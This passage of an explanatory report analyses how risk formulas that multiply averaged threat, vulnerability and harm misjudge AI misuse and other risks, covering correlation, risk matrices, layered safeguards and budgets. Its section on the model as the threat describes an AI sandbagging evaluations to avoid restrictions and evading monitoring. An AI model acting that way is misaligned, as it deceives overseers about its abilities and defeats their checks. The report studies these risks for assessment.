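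Suppose half of all actors make one attempt a year with a 10% chance of success, and the other half make nine attempts with a 30% chance. Multiplying the averages, five attempts and 20%, gives one expected success per actor per year. The true figure is (1 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.3) / 2 = 1.4, so the covariance is 0.4. If the frequent attackers were the less skilled ones, the true figure would be (1 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.6, and the product of the averages would be too high.

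Negative correlation is plausible when more valuable targets are better protected. Suppose criminals attack a bank and a shop equally often. They succeed 1% of the time at the bank, where they take $100 million, and 20% of the time at the shop, where they take $10,000. The average loss is about $0.5 million per attempt, but multiplying the average chance of success by the average amount at stake gives about $5.3 million.

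The size of the error depends on how much the factors vary as well as on how closely they are related:

E[TV] / (E[T]E[V]) = 1 + r × (SD of T / E[T]) × (SD of V / E[V])

Here r is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures typical distance from the average. If each factor's standard deviation is 20% of its average, even a perfect correlation changes the total by 4%. If each factor's standard deviation is twice its average, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the total. Analysts can therefore ignore correlation between factors that hardly vary, but not between factors that differ tenfold from one actor tier to the next.

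Assessors can correct for correlation only if they have measured the factors in real units. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that scores such as 1 to 5 are too coarse to show how one factor changes with another. Brown and Cox note that ignoring correlations can also put two risks in the wrong order.

### Ninety novices and ten experts

An invented example shows how large the error can become when three factors rise together:

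| | Number of actors | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 90 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Experts | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 600 |
| Average actor | | 1.9 | 0.039 | 2.9 | |

Multiplying the averages gives 100 × 1.9 × 0.039 × 2.9, or about 21 units of harm a year. Adding the harm from the two groups gives about 601 units, about 28 times as much.

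Part of the error comes from underestimating the number of successful attacks. Using the averages gives 7.4 a year, but the actual number is 30.9 because the people who try most often are also the most skilled. The rest comes from underestimating the harm per successful attack. The average harm of 2.9 mostly reflects the 90 novices, but they carry out only 0.9 of the 30.9 successful attacks, and the average harm across those 30.9 attacks is 19.4.

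As with the floods, an analyst could still get the right answer by multiplying conditional averages. There are 190 attempts a year, 16.3% of them succeed, and each success does 19.4 units of harm on average, so the product is again 601 units a year. But to calculate the 16.3% and the 19.4, the analyst needs to know how attempts and successes divide between novices and experts, and with that information might as well add up the harm from each group.

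The averages also don't show which safeguards would help. Halving the novices' chance of success would prevent less than half a unit of harm a year, while cutting the experts' chance by a tenth would prevent 60 units.

### How one AI release can change every factor

A new AI model may bring in more attackers, make their attacks succeed more often and increase the damage each successful attack does. If it doubles all three, total harm rises eightfold.

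The changes can also reinforce each other. Murray and colleagues note that attackers who are more likely to succeed waste less on failed attacks and profit more, which may attract more attackers. Anterola and colleagues expect that if AI systems come to run whole attacks by themselves, the number of attacks may depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack. AI capability would then drive both threat and vulnerability.

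In the earlier example of attackers with a 1% or a 3% chance of success, uncertainty about the model's capability made the product only a fifth too low. The error can be far larger when the range is wider and the harm also depends on capability. Suppose a new model is equally likely to leave the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success unchanged or to raise all three tenfold. Each factor then rises 5.5-fold on average, and multiplying these averages gives a rise in total harm of about 166-fold. But total harm either stays the same or rises a thousandfold, so its average rise is about 500-fold.

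Analysts can't assume that every correlation makes the product too low, because some could make it too high. With better tools, for example, criminals who used to attack small firms might try large ones, where they could do more damage but would face stronger defences. SaferAI paired scenarios for small and large targets to look for this shift, and Murray and colleagues found no clear sign of it for ransomware and mixed signs for utilities.

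### When the model itself is the threat

Analysts usually get evidence about human attackers and evidence about the AI model from different sources. The sources are no longer separate if the model is the threat actor. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the online guide to the Shanghai framework, identifies the threat source as an outside attacker for misuse and as the model's own tendency to undermine human control for loss of control. The same training produces that tendency and the skills the model would need to act on it, and further training can change both.

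Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes deployment environment, threat source and capability as interconnected. It tested 18 models available by July 2025. Most stayed in the green zone for deception and scheming, but several reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, reached the yellow zone. This is only weak evidence that capability and dangerous tendencies increase together, because the group was small and the models differed in many other ways.

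A model could also deliberately do badly on an evaluation to avoid restrictions, which would distort the measurement of its abilities. Shanghai AI Lab tested for this behaviour, called sandbagging. Suppose a model's test score suggests that it would succeed at sabotage 5% of the time. There is a 10% chance that it would attempt sabotage and hid its skills during testing, in which case it would actually succeed half the time. Otherwise, it would never attempt sabotage and the score is accurate. Multiplying the 10% by the score gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but the true probability of successful sabotage is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, ten times higher.

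Anthropic's formula for misalignment avoids part of this problem because it estimates harm conditional on misalignment occurring. The share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent must also be conditional on misalignment. It should reflect how well monitoring works against a model that may be trying to evade it, and ordinary models provide little evidence about that.

### What SaferAI and CeSIA assume

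SaferAI's cyber model already includes some dependence between the factors, since each estimate applies to one actor tier and one level of AI capability. A higher test score can therefore raise the estimated number of actors, chance of success and harm together.

Taking all the factors from one expert at a time preserves another kind of dependence, the correlation between an expert's estimates of different factors. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success, and another, more impressed by AI, expects 1,000 attempts with a 10% chance. They therefore expect 1 and 100 successful attacks, an average of 50.5. Mixing their answers at random would give an average of 550 × 0.055, or about 30.

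Once the computer has chosen a test score and an expert, it draws the number of actors and the chance of success separately, which leaves out the covariance between them. Murray and colleagues say they did this because of the computation needed for a network in which every factor depends on every other. They also treat alternative routes to the same goal as independent. They acknowledge that, because each step in their model either succeeds or fails, it cannot represent an intruder who gets in but leaves traces that might make them easier to catch later.

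CeSIA makes stronger assumptions about the steps of a cyberattack. Anterola and colleagues say that they neglect correlation between steps and do not condition each step's probability on actor tier. Suppose an attack has six steps, and half of the attackers are skilled and pass each step with probability 0.9, while the other half pass each with probability 0.4. The average for a single step is 0.65, and raising that to the sixth power gives 7.5%. But 53% of the skilled attackers and 0.4% of the others complete all six steps, for an average of about 27%.

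The difference arises because less skilled attackers are more likely to fail at each step. By the last step, 98% of the remaining attackers are skilled, and the chance of passing it is 0.89 rather than 0.65. Experts estimating the chance of passing a late step may forget to allow for this, which could help explain why CeSIA's step-by-step calculation for ransomware against small firms gave a much lower chance of success than its baseline. The $67.9 billion estimate of added harm does not use the step-by-step figures, so this problem does not affect it.

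Two other simplifications could affect CeSIA's totals. First, CeSIA multiplies all AI-enabled harm by one exposure figure for each release condition, although the general formula allows a separate figure for each pathway. Suppose identity checks prevent 90% of the added harm from low-skill attackers but only 20% of the added harm from better-equipped groups. With CeSIA's numbers, about $19.6 billion of harm a year would remain. If the developer applied the 90% to everyone, it would expect only $6.8 billion a year to remain.

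CeSIA also adds up its pathways as if they were separate, but Anterola and colleagues point out that criminals can use stolen logins for ransomware attacks. If 1,000 stolen logins lead to 50 ransomware attacks and AI doubles the thefts, there may be 50 more ransomware attacks. An analyst who estimates the rows for theft and ransomware separately could miss them. If the row for theft already includes the harm from ransomware, adding the rows counts that harm twice. SaferAI faced the same difficulty with criminals who steal logins and sell them to others, and Murray and colleagues suggest linking the models of the two crimes.

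For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues condition each stage on actor tier, because a team with enough laboratory skill for one stage is more likely to succeed at the next. They leave open whether experts' estimates would fully capture this link between stages.

### Separate tiers and shared causes

The simplest fix is to estimate each actor tier separately and add the results. This gives the correct total for the 90 novices and ten experts because everyone within each group is alike. Real tiers are less uniform. Suppose five of the experts make 18 attempts a year with a 0.5 chance of success, and the other five make two attempts with a 0.1 chance. The experts still average ten attempts and a 0.3 chance, so the estimate is still 601, but total harm is 921.

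Analysts could divide the experts again, but each new tier would need its own estimates. SaferAI's 50 estimates per expert covered only one tier, so covering five tiers in the same detail would take 250 per expert.

Bayesian networks offer a more economical repair if analysts know why the factors move together. They add the shared cause to the diagram and draw arrows from it to each factor it affects. Murray and colleagues give the example of an attacker's skill, which affects many steps of an attack. If the steps are independent once the skill level is known, then:

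P(all steps succeed) = sum over skill levels k of P(k) × P(step 1 | k) × P(step 2 | k) × …

This is how the six-step example arrived at 27%. The analyst multiplied the steps within each skill level and averaged only at the end.

The number of probabilities needed depends on how many arrows the network has. Ten independent yes-or-no events require ten probabilities. Adding one shared cause with two levels raises this to 21, one for the cause and two for each event. If every event can depend on all the earlier ones, the number is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023.

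SaferAI avoids most of this work because a failed step ends the attack, so the analyst only has to estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. The resulting network gives the overall chance of success, but Murray and colleagues warn that analysts cannot use it to work out other things, such as how success at one step changes the chance of success at any other.

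If analysts expect two factors to be related but can't identify the cause, they can use a copula. This is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. Suppose the number of attempts is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000, and the chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The analyst then chooses how often both are high or both are low:

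| Share of cases in which both are high or both are low | Expected successful attacks per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 50% (independent) | 30 |
| 75% | 40 |
| 100% | 50.5 |

Murray and colleagues describe copulas but leave them out of their cyber model for simplicity. Using a copula would also require estimating the strength of the dependence, and there is little data on how the number of AI-assisted attackers varies with their success. The table can still be useful without that estimate, because the strength of the dependence doesn't matter if an official would make the same decision for 10 successful attacks as for 50.

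### Routes that can replace each other

Multiplying the steps of an attack assumes that the attacker needs all of them. Often there are several ways to complete a step, and one is enough. For example, an intruder may get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If the attacker can try every route and the routes are independent:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

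If three independent routes each work with probability 0.1, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27. An analyst who includes only one route will get 0.1, and one who mistakenly treats all three as required steps will get 0.001.

Anterola and colleagues use this "or" formula in their model of biological attacks, both for acquiring an agent and for delivering it. They warn that a simple chain underestimates the risk if attackers have alternatives at either stage. They have not settled whether the alternatives are real enough to justify the formula, and think the answer may depend on the actor tier.

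Positive correlation makes an attacker more likely to pass every step in a chain but less likely to find at least one route that works, because the routes tend to fail together. If three routes each have a 0.1 chance of working and the same conditions decide whether all of them work, the chance that at least one works is still 0.1. If no two routes ever work at the same time, the chance is 0.3, the highest possible.

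Routes can also share a step. Suppose two routes both start with the same break-in, which succeeds half the time, and each then has its own second step with a 0.4 chance of success. Each route works with probability 0.2, so treating them as independent gives a 0.36 probability that at least one works. The correct probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.32, because a failed break-in rules out both routes. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps only once.

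Sometimes an attacker can try only one route. A thief might send stolen data out through disguised internet traffic or have an employee carry it out on a memory stick, but trying both would increase the risk of exposure. Murray and colleagues treat this as a choice, so the chance of success is that of the route the thief picks. If each of three routes has a 0.1 chance of success, the overall chance is also 0.1.

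### Safeguards that fail together

AI developers often use several safeguards so that an attack must get past all of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes the universal practice of recommending such layers without calculating how much each contributes. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets through is the product of their failure rates. For example, three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together 0.1% of the time.

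Without independence, they could all fail together up to 10% of the time. This happens if the same attacks defeat all three. The figure can't be higher, because all three cannot fail more often than any one of them does. It could also be zero, if no attack defeats all three. For safeguards with failure rates a, b and c, the limits are:

max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(a, b, c)

Adding safeguards widens the gap between risk estimates that assume independent failures and those that assume correlated ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. Ten of them would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they shared every weakness.

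There is good evidence that systems built separately can share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same software. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Nogueira and colleagues found the same with code from twelve AI models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. Other research described in the paper found that AI models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

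These studies suggest that a developer shouldn't assume that, for example, a model that refuses dangerous requests and a filter built from a similar model will fail independently. The studies tested ordinary programs and AI models, so they don't show how often safeguards against misuse fail together.

*SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered AI safeguards, shows how a shared weakness limits the benefit of adding layers. Suppose a common flaw disables every safeguard in 1% of cases, and otherwise each fails independently 10% of the time. Three safeguards then all fail in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, of cases. A fourth reduces this to 1.01%, but adding more can never bring it below 1%. To get below 1%, the developer has to reduce the common flaw, for example by using different suppliers, training data or detection methods.

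Failure rates also depend on who is attacking. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) assumes that each of n defences fails with the same probability p, and gives the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With three defences, each with a failure rate p of 0.1, and 1,000 attempts, L is 63%. The paper notes that AI might help attackers invent better tactics and so raise p. If p doubled for all three defences, the chance that a given attempt gets past all three would rise eightfold, and L would be over 99.9%.

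The paper calls it conservative to use one average failure rate for all the defences. This is correct when the defences differ in how often they fail. If one of two defences never fails and the other always does, no attacks succeed, but using the average rate of 0.5 for both gives an estimate of a quarter. The average is not conservative when attackers differ in ability. If half of attackers can defeat both defences and the rest can defeat neither, each defence fails half the time and the estimate is again a quarter, but half of attacks succeed.

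A developer can replace these assumptions with a measurement by testing the safeguards together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test attacks get past the first safeguard, 40 of those get past the second, and 20 of those get past the third. The combined failure rate is 2%, twenty times the 0.1% expected if the safeguards were independent. Measuring very low rates requires many tests. If none of 1,000 attacks gets through, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%.

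### What these repairs cannot do about attackers' reactions

Some of the problems that adaptive attackers cause are ordinary correlations. When Brown and Cox's terrorist group could investigate plan B, for example, multiplying the chance of an attempt by the chance that the plan would work gave 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The true chance of a successful attack through B was 0.6, and the difference of 0.24 is the covariance between the two factors. An analyst who knows about the group's research can include that research in a Bayesian network.

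Brown and Cox's objection to Ezell also applies here, because an analyst who does not know what the attackers can find out cannot estimate the covariance.

A correlation can also give the wrong idea of what would happen if the defences changed, because it only describes what tends to occur together under present conditions. Suppose a bank posts guards at the branches that robbers attack most. Its records will show more robberies at guarded branches, but adding a guard elsewhere would not cause robberies there.

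Suppose, in the example of 90 novices and ten experts, that a new safeguard cuts the experts' chance of success from 0.3 to 0.03. An analyst who treats the two tiers separately will predict that harm falls from 601 to 61. But if the experts switch to another company's AI model, where their chance of success is 0.25, harm will fall only to 501. The analyst's estimates for both tiers were right before the safeguard was added, but the prediction fails because the experts switch models.

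A Bayesian network could include the experts' choice as another event that depends on the safeguards, but the probabilities of that choice would have to come from another source.

Attackers' methods can change even without a new safeguard. Murray and colleagues give the example of the ransomware group Cl0p, which was once known for both locking files and stealing data but increasingly only steals data. A network in which the attacker must lock files no longer describes such attacks, even if it represents the correlations between its steps accurately.

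The limits on combined failure have the same weakness. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time cannot all fail at once more than 10% of the time, whatever the correlation between them. But if attackers study the safeguards until each one fails half the time, that limit rises to 50%.

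## When the product ranks risks in the wrong order

An official who only needs to rank two risks can accept estimates that are wrong by the same factor. But ignoring the correlation between threat and vulnerability can make one estimate too high and the other too low, as can badly chosen scores or averages that mix different kinds of attacker. The result may be a rank reversal, in which the smaller risk is ranked above the larger one.

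### Threat and vulnerability in opposite directions

Suppose a developer has not decided between two equally likely plans for releasing a new model. If it offers a public service with strong safeguards, the threat (the probability that someone attempts a certain attack) is 0.9 and the vulnerability (the probability that the attempt succeeds) is 0.1. If it gives vetted customers a version with weak safeguards, the threat is 0.1 and the vulnerability is 0.9. For a second model, threat and vulnerability are both 0.4 under any plan. A successful attack would do the same harm with either model.

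| | Average threat | Average vulnerability | Product of the averages | True probability of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Second model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The product of the averages ranks the first model as the riskiest, but that model's true risk is only 0.09 under either plan. The product overstates the risk because it leaves out a covariance of −0.16.

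Positive correlation can cause the opposite mistake. If the first model's threat and vulnerability were both 0.9 under one plan and both 0.1 under the other, each would still average 0.5, and the product of the averages would be 0.25. The true probability would be (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. A third model with a constant 0.6 for both would have a true probability of 0.36, so multiplying averages would rank it as riskier than the first model even though it is less risky.

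Some rankings hold whatever the correlation between threat and vulnerability, because the limits on how often safeguards fail together also apply to these two factors. If both average 0.5, the true probability of a successful attack could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so the averages alone can't show whether the first model is riskier than the second. But if both average 0.8, the probability is at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and if both average 0.2, it is at most 0.2. Analysts can therefore trust the order of these last two risks, and need to study correlation only when the ranges overlap.

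### Scores that stand for powers of ten

Many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. This gives the right order if the scores are proportional to the real quantities, so that a likelihood score of 4 means twice the probability of a score of 2. On some scales, each step instead means ten times more:

| | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product of scores | Expected harm per year |
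|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1 (1 in 100,000 a year) | 5 ($10 billion) | 5 | $100,000 |
| Accident | 2 (1 in 10,000 a year) | 3 ($100 million) | 6 | $10,000 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the accident above the catastrophe, although the catastrophe has ten times the expected harm. Adding them gives 6 for the catastrophe and 5 for the accident, which is the right order, because each point on either scale represents a tenfold increase.

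Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, gives an example in which the ranking depends entirely on the rule used. Analysts score two imaginary bioterrorism agents from 1 to 6 on how accessible, transmissible and virulent they are. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 and 6 as high.

| Rule | Agent A (3, 3, 6) | Agent B (4, 4, 4) | Larger risk |
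|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the words | Medium, medium, high | Medium, medium, medium | A |
| Add the scores | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| Multiply the scores | 54 | 64 | B |

(Rozell prints 36 instead of 54, which doesn't change the order.) Nobody can tell which rule is right without knowing what a point on each scale stands for.

Rozell also warns about open-ended top categories. One scale for biological agents put every disease that sickens more than 20% of people in its top band, so a disease that sickened 21% would get the same rating as one that sickened 90%. Rozell recommends a simple model with real numbers for only the most important factors, or openly subjective expert judgement if there is no time for a model. Real numbers let analysts state how uncertain a threat estimate is, though they don't make the estimate more reliable.

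### Attackers of different skill

Records of past attacks can mislead analysts too. Brown and Cox invent data for two kinds of attack and two groups of attackers:

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

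Attack B succeeds about twice as often as attack A for elite attackers, and also for ordinary ones. But elite attackers made most of the attempts at A, so a defender who sees only the bottom row will think A is about four times as likely to succeed. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

If the defender blocks A completely and all the attackers switch to B, about 230 of the 2,111 attacks will succeed at the 11% rate in the bottom row. At the separate rates for each group, about 919 elite and 110 ordinary attacks will succeed, or about 1,030 in all, compared with 615 before the defender blocked A.

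The example doesn't explain why elite attackers would use A 1,000 times and B only 11 times if B works so much better. Perhaps they do more damage with A. Or they may use B only on the rare occasions when it is almost certain to work, in which case attackers forced to switch to B would succeed much less than 91% of the time. In either case, blocking A could be the right choice. To find out, the defender would need to know why attackers chose A or B, and splitting the records by skill doesn't show that.

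The bottom row is still useful for comparing past harm. Attack A led to 505 successes and B to 110, so A has done more harm if every success does the same damage. An AI company could use such totals to report which kind of misuse has hurt more people, but it should check whether skilled users favour one kind before using the totals to choose safeguards.

### What Cox found about risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour from green for low risk to red for high. Brown and Cox report that DHS required grant applicants to submit matrices of threat against consequence.

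Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the reasoning with a two-by-two matrix. If likelihood and severity are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and each is split at 0.5, then each of the four cells contains a quarter of all hazards. The cell where both are high is red, the cell where both are low is green, and the other two are yellow.

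The colours guarantee the right order only when one hazard is red and the other is green, and the chance of drawing such a pair is 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 12.5%. Two hazards of the same colour tie, and a yellow hazard can be larger than a red one. For example, a yellow hazard of 0.45 × 0.95 is about 0.43, while a red one of 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.30. The matrix still gets some of the other 87.5% of pairs right, since red hazards are usually larger than yellow ones.

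Matrices do much worse when severe hazards are rare and mild ones common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains an example from Cox in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75, a hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05 and a risk of 0.035, and the matrix rates it medium. With this constant, every low-rated hazard has a risk of at least 0.125, and every medium-rated hazard has a risk below that. The matrix therefore puts every pair of a low-rated and a medium-rated hazard in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would put about half of them in the right order.

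Redrawing the colours can't fully solve the problem. Risk is likelihood times severity, so hazards of equal risk lie along a curve, but the cells of a matrix are rectangles. Cox set three modest conditions: every red hazard should have a higher risk than every green one, a small increase in likelihood and severity should not turn green straight into red, and cells with equal risks should share a colour as far as possible at the two extremes. According to Eight to Late, only one colouring of a matrix with three bands on each side meets all three. It makes the lowest band on each side green, the top right cell red and everything else yellow. Even with this colouring, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.3 and the maximum severity of 1 is green, while one with 0.55 for both is yellow, although each has a risk of about 0.3.

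Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that people in Canada could catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while the highest risk rated low was 3. However, the risks rated low covered a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3.

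The researchers found a reversal only by inventing further infections that fitted the pattern in the data. The matrix rated two of these medium, although their risks of 0.21 and 0.5 were smaller than that of a real virus it rated low. Twelve infections, whose severity the researchers judged themselves, are too few to show how often reversals happen, but they show that negative correlation alone doesn't make a matrix useless.

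### A ten-level matrix for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, break a scenario's probability into steps, but then use a matrix to turn likelihood and severity into a rating from 0 to 9. Most of the likelihood bands are tenfold wide. The severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, so each starts 20 to about 140 times higher than the one before. Yet in much of the table, moving up one severity band adds one point to the rating, the same as moving up one likelihood band. Anyone who uses the ratings to compare expected deaths will therefore often give severity too little weight:

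| Scenario | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 chance of 1,000 deaths | 7 | 200 |
| 1 in 2,000 chance of 100 million deaths | 6 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 50 chance of 100 deaths | 5 | 2 |
| 1 in 20,000 chance of 1 million deaths | 4 | 50 |

The scenario rated 6 has 250 times as many expected deaths as the one rated 7, and the scenario rated 4 has 25 times as many as the one rated 5. A company might deliberately rate catastrophes higher than their expected harm warrants, because society may never recover from them, but these reversals rate them lower.

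The bands are so wide that a rating of 4 covers anything from 0.01 to 350 expected deaths. Comparing the limits of all the cells shows that a higher rating usually guarantees more expected deaths only when two scenarios are at least four levels apart. If most AI harms are either common and minor or rare and catastrophic, they follow the pattern that caused the worst results in Cox's example.

The severity bands can also give equal losses different ratings. Most bands treat one death as equivalent to $10 million, but the fourth starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, which is $1 million per death. The $40 billion may be a misprint for $400 billion. As the table stands, a $100 billion loss falls into the fourth band, while 10,000 deaths, equivalent to the same amount at $10 million each, fall into the third.

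Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands to avoid false precision about events that have never happened. That is a good reason to give a range, but the range doesn't have to become a single rating. Their summary gives the highest rating in each group of scenarios, so that milder scenarios don't dilute it. If the first two scenarios in the table belonged to the same group, the summary would show the scenario rated 7 and omit the one with far more expected deaths. Both would remain in the full record, which Wisakanto and colleagues tell users to read alongside the summary.

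Vatanpour and colleagues describe a possible fix from a safe drinking water programme in Alberta, Canada. Assessors give each band a number, multiply the numbers, and base the rating on the product. If the numbers were the lower limits of the AI bands, the first scenario in the table would score 0.1 × 700 = 70 and the second 0.0001 × 3.5 million = 350, which is the right order. There would still be errors within each band, but the ratings would no longer add a bias against severe outcomes.

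### Matrices as a first screen

Vatanpour and colleagues don't want organisations to abandon matrices, but they want the results to inform decisions without determining them. They say staff can use matrices quickly, and that filling one in can start a useful discussion about what might go wrong and how well prepared the organisation is. They quote an international standard that lists similar strengths, along with a limitation that matters for totals: users can't say how many low risks add up to a medium one.

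Screening is easier than ranking because it only has to avoid discarding a large risk. DHS did something like this for chemical plants. More than 29,000 sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals filled in a short questionnaire, and DHS selected about 6,400 for regulation based on the possible consequences. The National Research Council found that the ratings seemed to depend almost entirely on casualties. That is reasonable for a first pass, since a plant where even the worst attack would hurt few people is unlikely to be among the largest risks. But DHS also sorted the 6,400 into four tiers of risk, and the council could not determine how threat and vulnerability affected the sorting.

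An AI company could use the ten-level matrix in a similar way. If its highest-rated scenario is an 8, with at least 4,000 expected deaths, the company can postpone work on any single scenario rated 4 or below, which has at most 350. But it should add up the low-rated scenarios before discarding them all, because a dozen with 350 expected deaths each would together exceed 4,000.

### From a ranking to a budget

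As RAND's example of New York and Des Moines showed, even a correct ranking doesn't settle how to spend a budget. The same problem arises when an organisation works down a list of risks and the defences differ in cost:

| Risk | Expected harm per year | Cost of the defence | Harm the defence prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Q | $60 million | $5 million | $25 million |
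| R | $40 million | $5 million | $20 million |

With $10 million to spend, an organisation that starts with the largest risk will protect against P and prevent $30 million of harm. If it instead ranks the defences by harm prevented per dollar, it will protect against Q and R and prevent $45 million.

*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) compared these approaches in simulations. Ranking by the size of the risk sometimes achieved only 60% of the greatest risk reduction possible within the budget. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets. Cox assumed that the factors were independent and evenly distributed and that defences did not affect each other, which favours the simple formulas.

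Small budgets are harder to allocate because organisations can't buy part of a defence. If protecting against R cost $6 million, it would still prevent more harm per dollar than protecting against P. But after protecting against Q, the organisation would have only $5 million left and couldn't afford to protect against R or P. It would prevent $25 million of harm, less than the $30 million it could have prevented by protecting against P.

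Some methods based on the product already take costs into account. *Towards a Comparable Cross-Sector Risk Analysis* (White, Burkhart and colleagues, 2016) describes how RAMCAP users calculate the risk from each threat to each asset with and without a defence, add up the reductions and divide by the defence's cost. The total includes the defence's benefit against every threat it helps with. If one measure cuts the top-ranked risk by $5 million and another cuts each of ten lower-ranked risks by $1 million, the second prevents twice as much harm.

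Calculating costs and benefits separately for each safeguard still ignores overlap between them. Suppose a developer can afford two of three equally expensive safeguards, and any one that works will stop an attack. Two are filters, each with a 60% chance of working, but they use the same technique, so either both work or neither does. The third is identity checks, which have a 50% chance of working, independently of the filters. A developer who ranked the safeguards individually would choose both filters, which together stop the attack 60% of the time. One filter and the identity checks would stop it 80% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.5).

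Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that priority lists fail when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated. Cox recommends comparing whole combinations, as investors do when they choose a portfolio. A developer who can afford two of three safeguards has only three pairs to compare, but one who can afford ten of 20 has 184,756 combinations to compare and would need to know how the safeguards' failures are related.

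### The weight on threat in US grants

The homeland security grant programmes show how much a ranking can depend on a weight that officials choose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which ran the grants, cut the weight on threat from the usual 0.20 to 0.10 for some programmes and gave the rest to consequence. The National Research Council gives two reasons. FEMA wanted the rankings to depend less on assumptions about today's attack methods, since terrorists might use new ones, and some programmes prepared communities for natural disasters as well as terrorism.

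The change could reverse the order of two cities. Suppose the first scores 0.9 for threat and 0.5 for consequence, and the second scores 0.3 and 0.6. If FEMA added the weighted scores:

| Weight on threat | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

In a true product, reducing the weight on threat from 0.20 to 0.10 would not change the order of the cities. It would halve every result, and the first city would stay ahead, with an unweighted product of 0.45 against 0.18.

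FEMA still set vulnerability to one everywhere, partly because it lacked the staff to assess every applicant before the deadlines set by Congress. Threat had little weight and population dominated the consequence score, so the council concluded that the formula was roughly using population as a substitute for risk. FEMA staff said grant recipients found this fairly acceptable, which is evidence about the formula's politics rather than its accuracy. The council recommended that FEMA openly acknowledge its reliance on population density.

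A low weight on threat makes sense for hospitals and emergency radios, which last for years and help in many kinds of disaster. It makes less sense for guards against a known plot, because a city where the police have just discovered a plot would barely move up the list.

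## How far attackers switch when access or safeguards change

In the example of pathways X and Y, splitting the safeguards became the better choice once about 35% of attackers chose again. To use a figure like that, a developer needs a rough estimate of how many attackers switch. The longest record comes from terrorism, because governments have sometimes protected one kind of target from a known date and left others as they were.

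### Metal detectors and embassy walls

Airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, and embassies tightened security a few years later. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied both measures using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their model predicts the count of each kind of attack from recent counts of all kinds, and estimates how much each count changed after a policy began.

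After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. According to NSF, the US government's science funder, the victims of these assassinations were officials and military personnel outside protected compounds.

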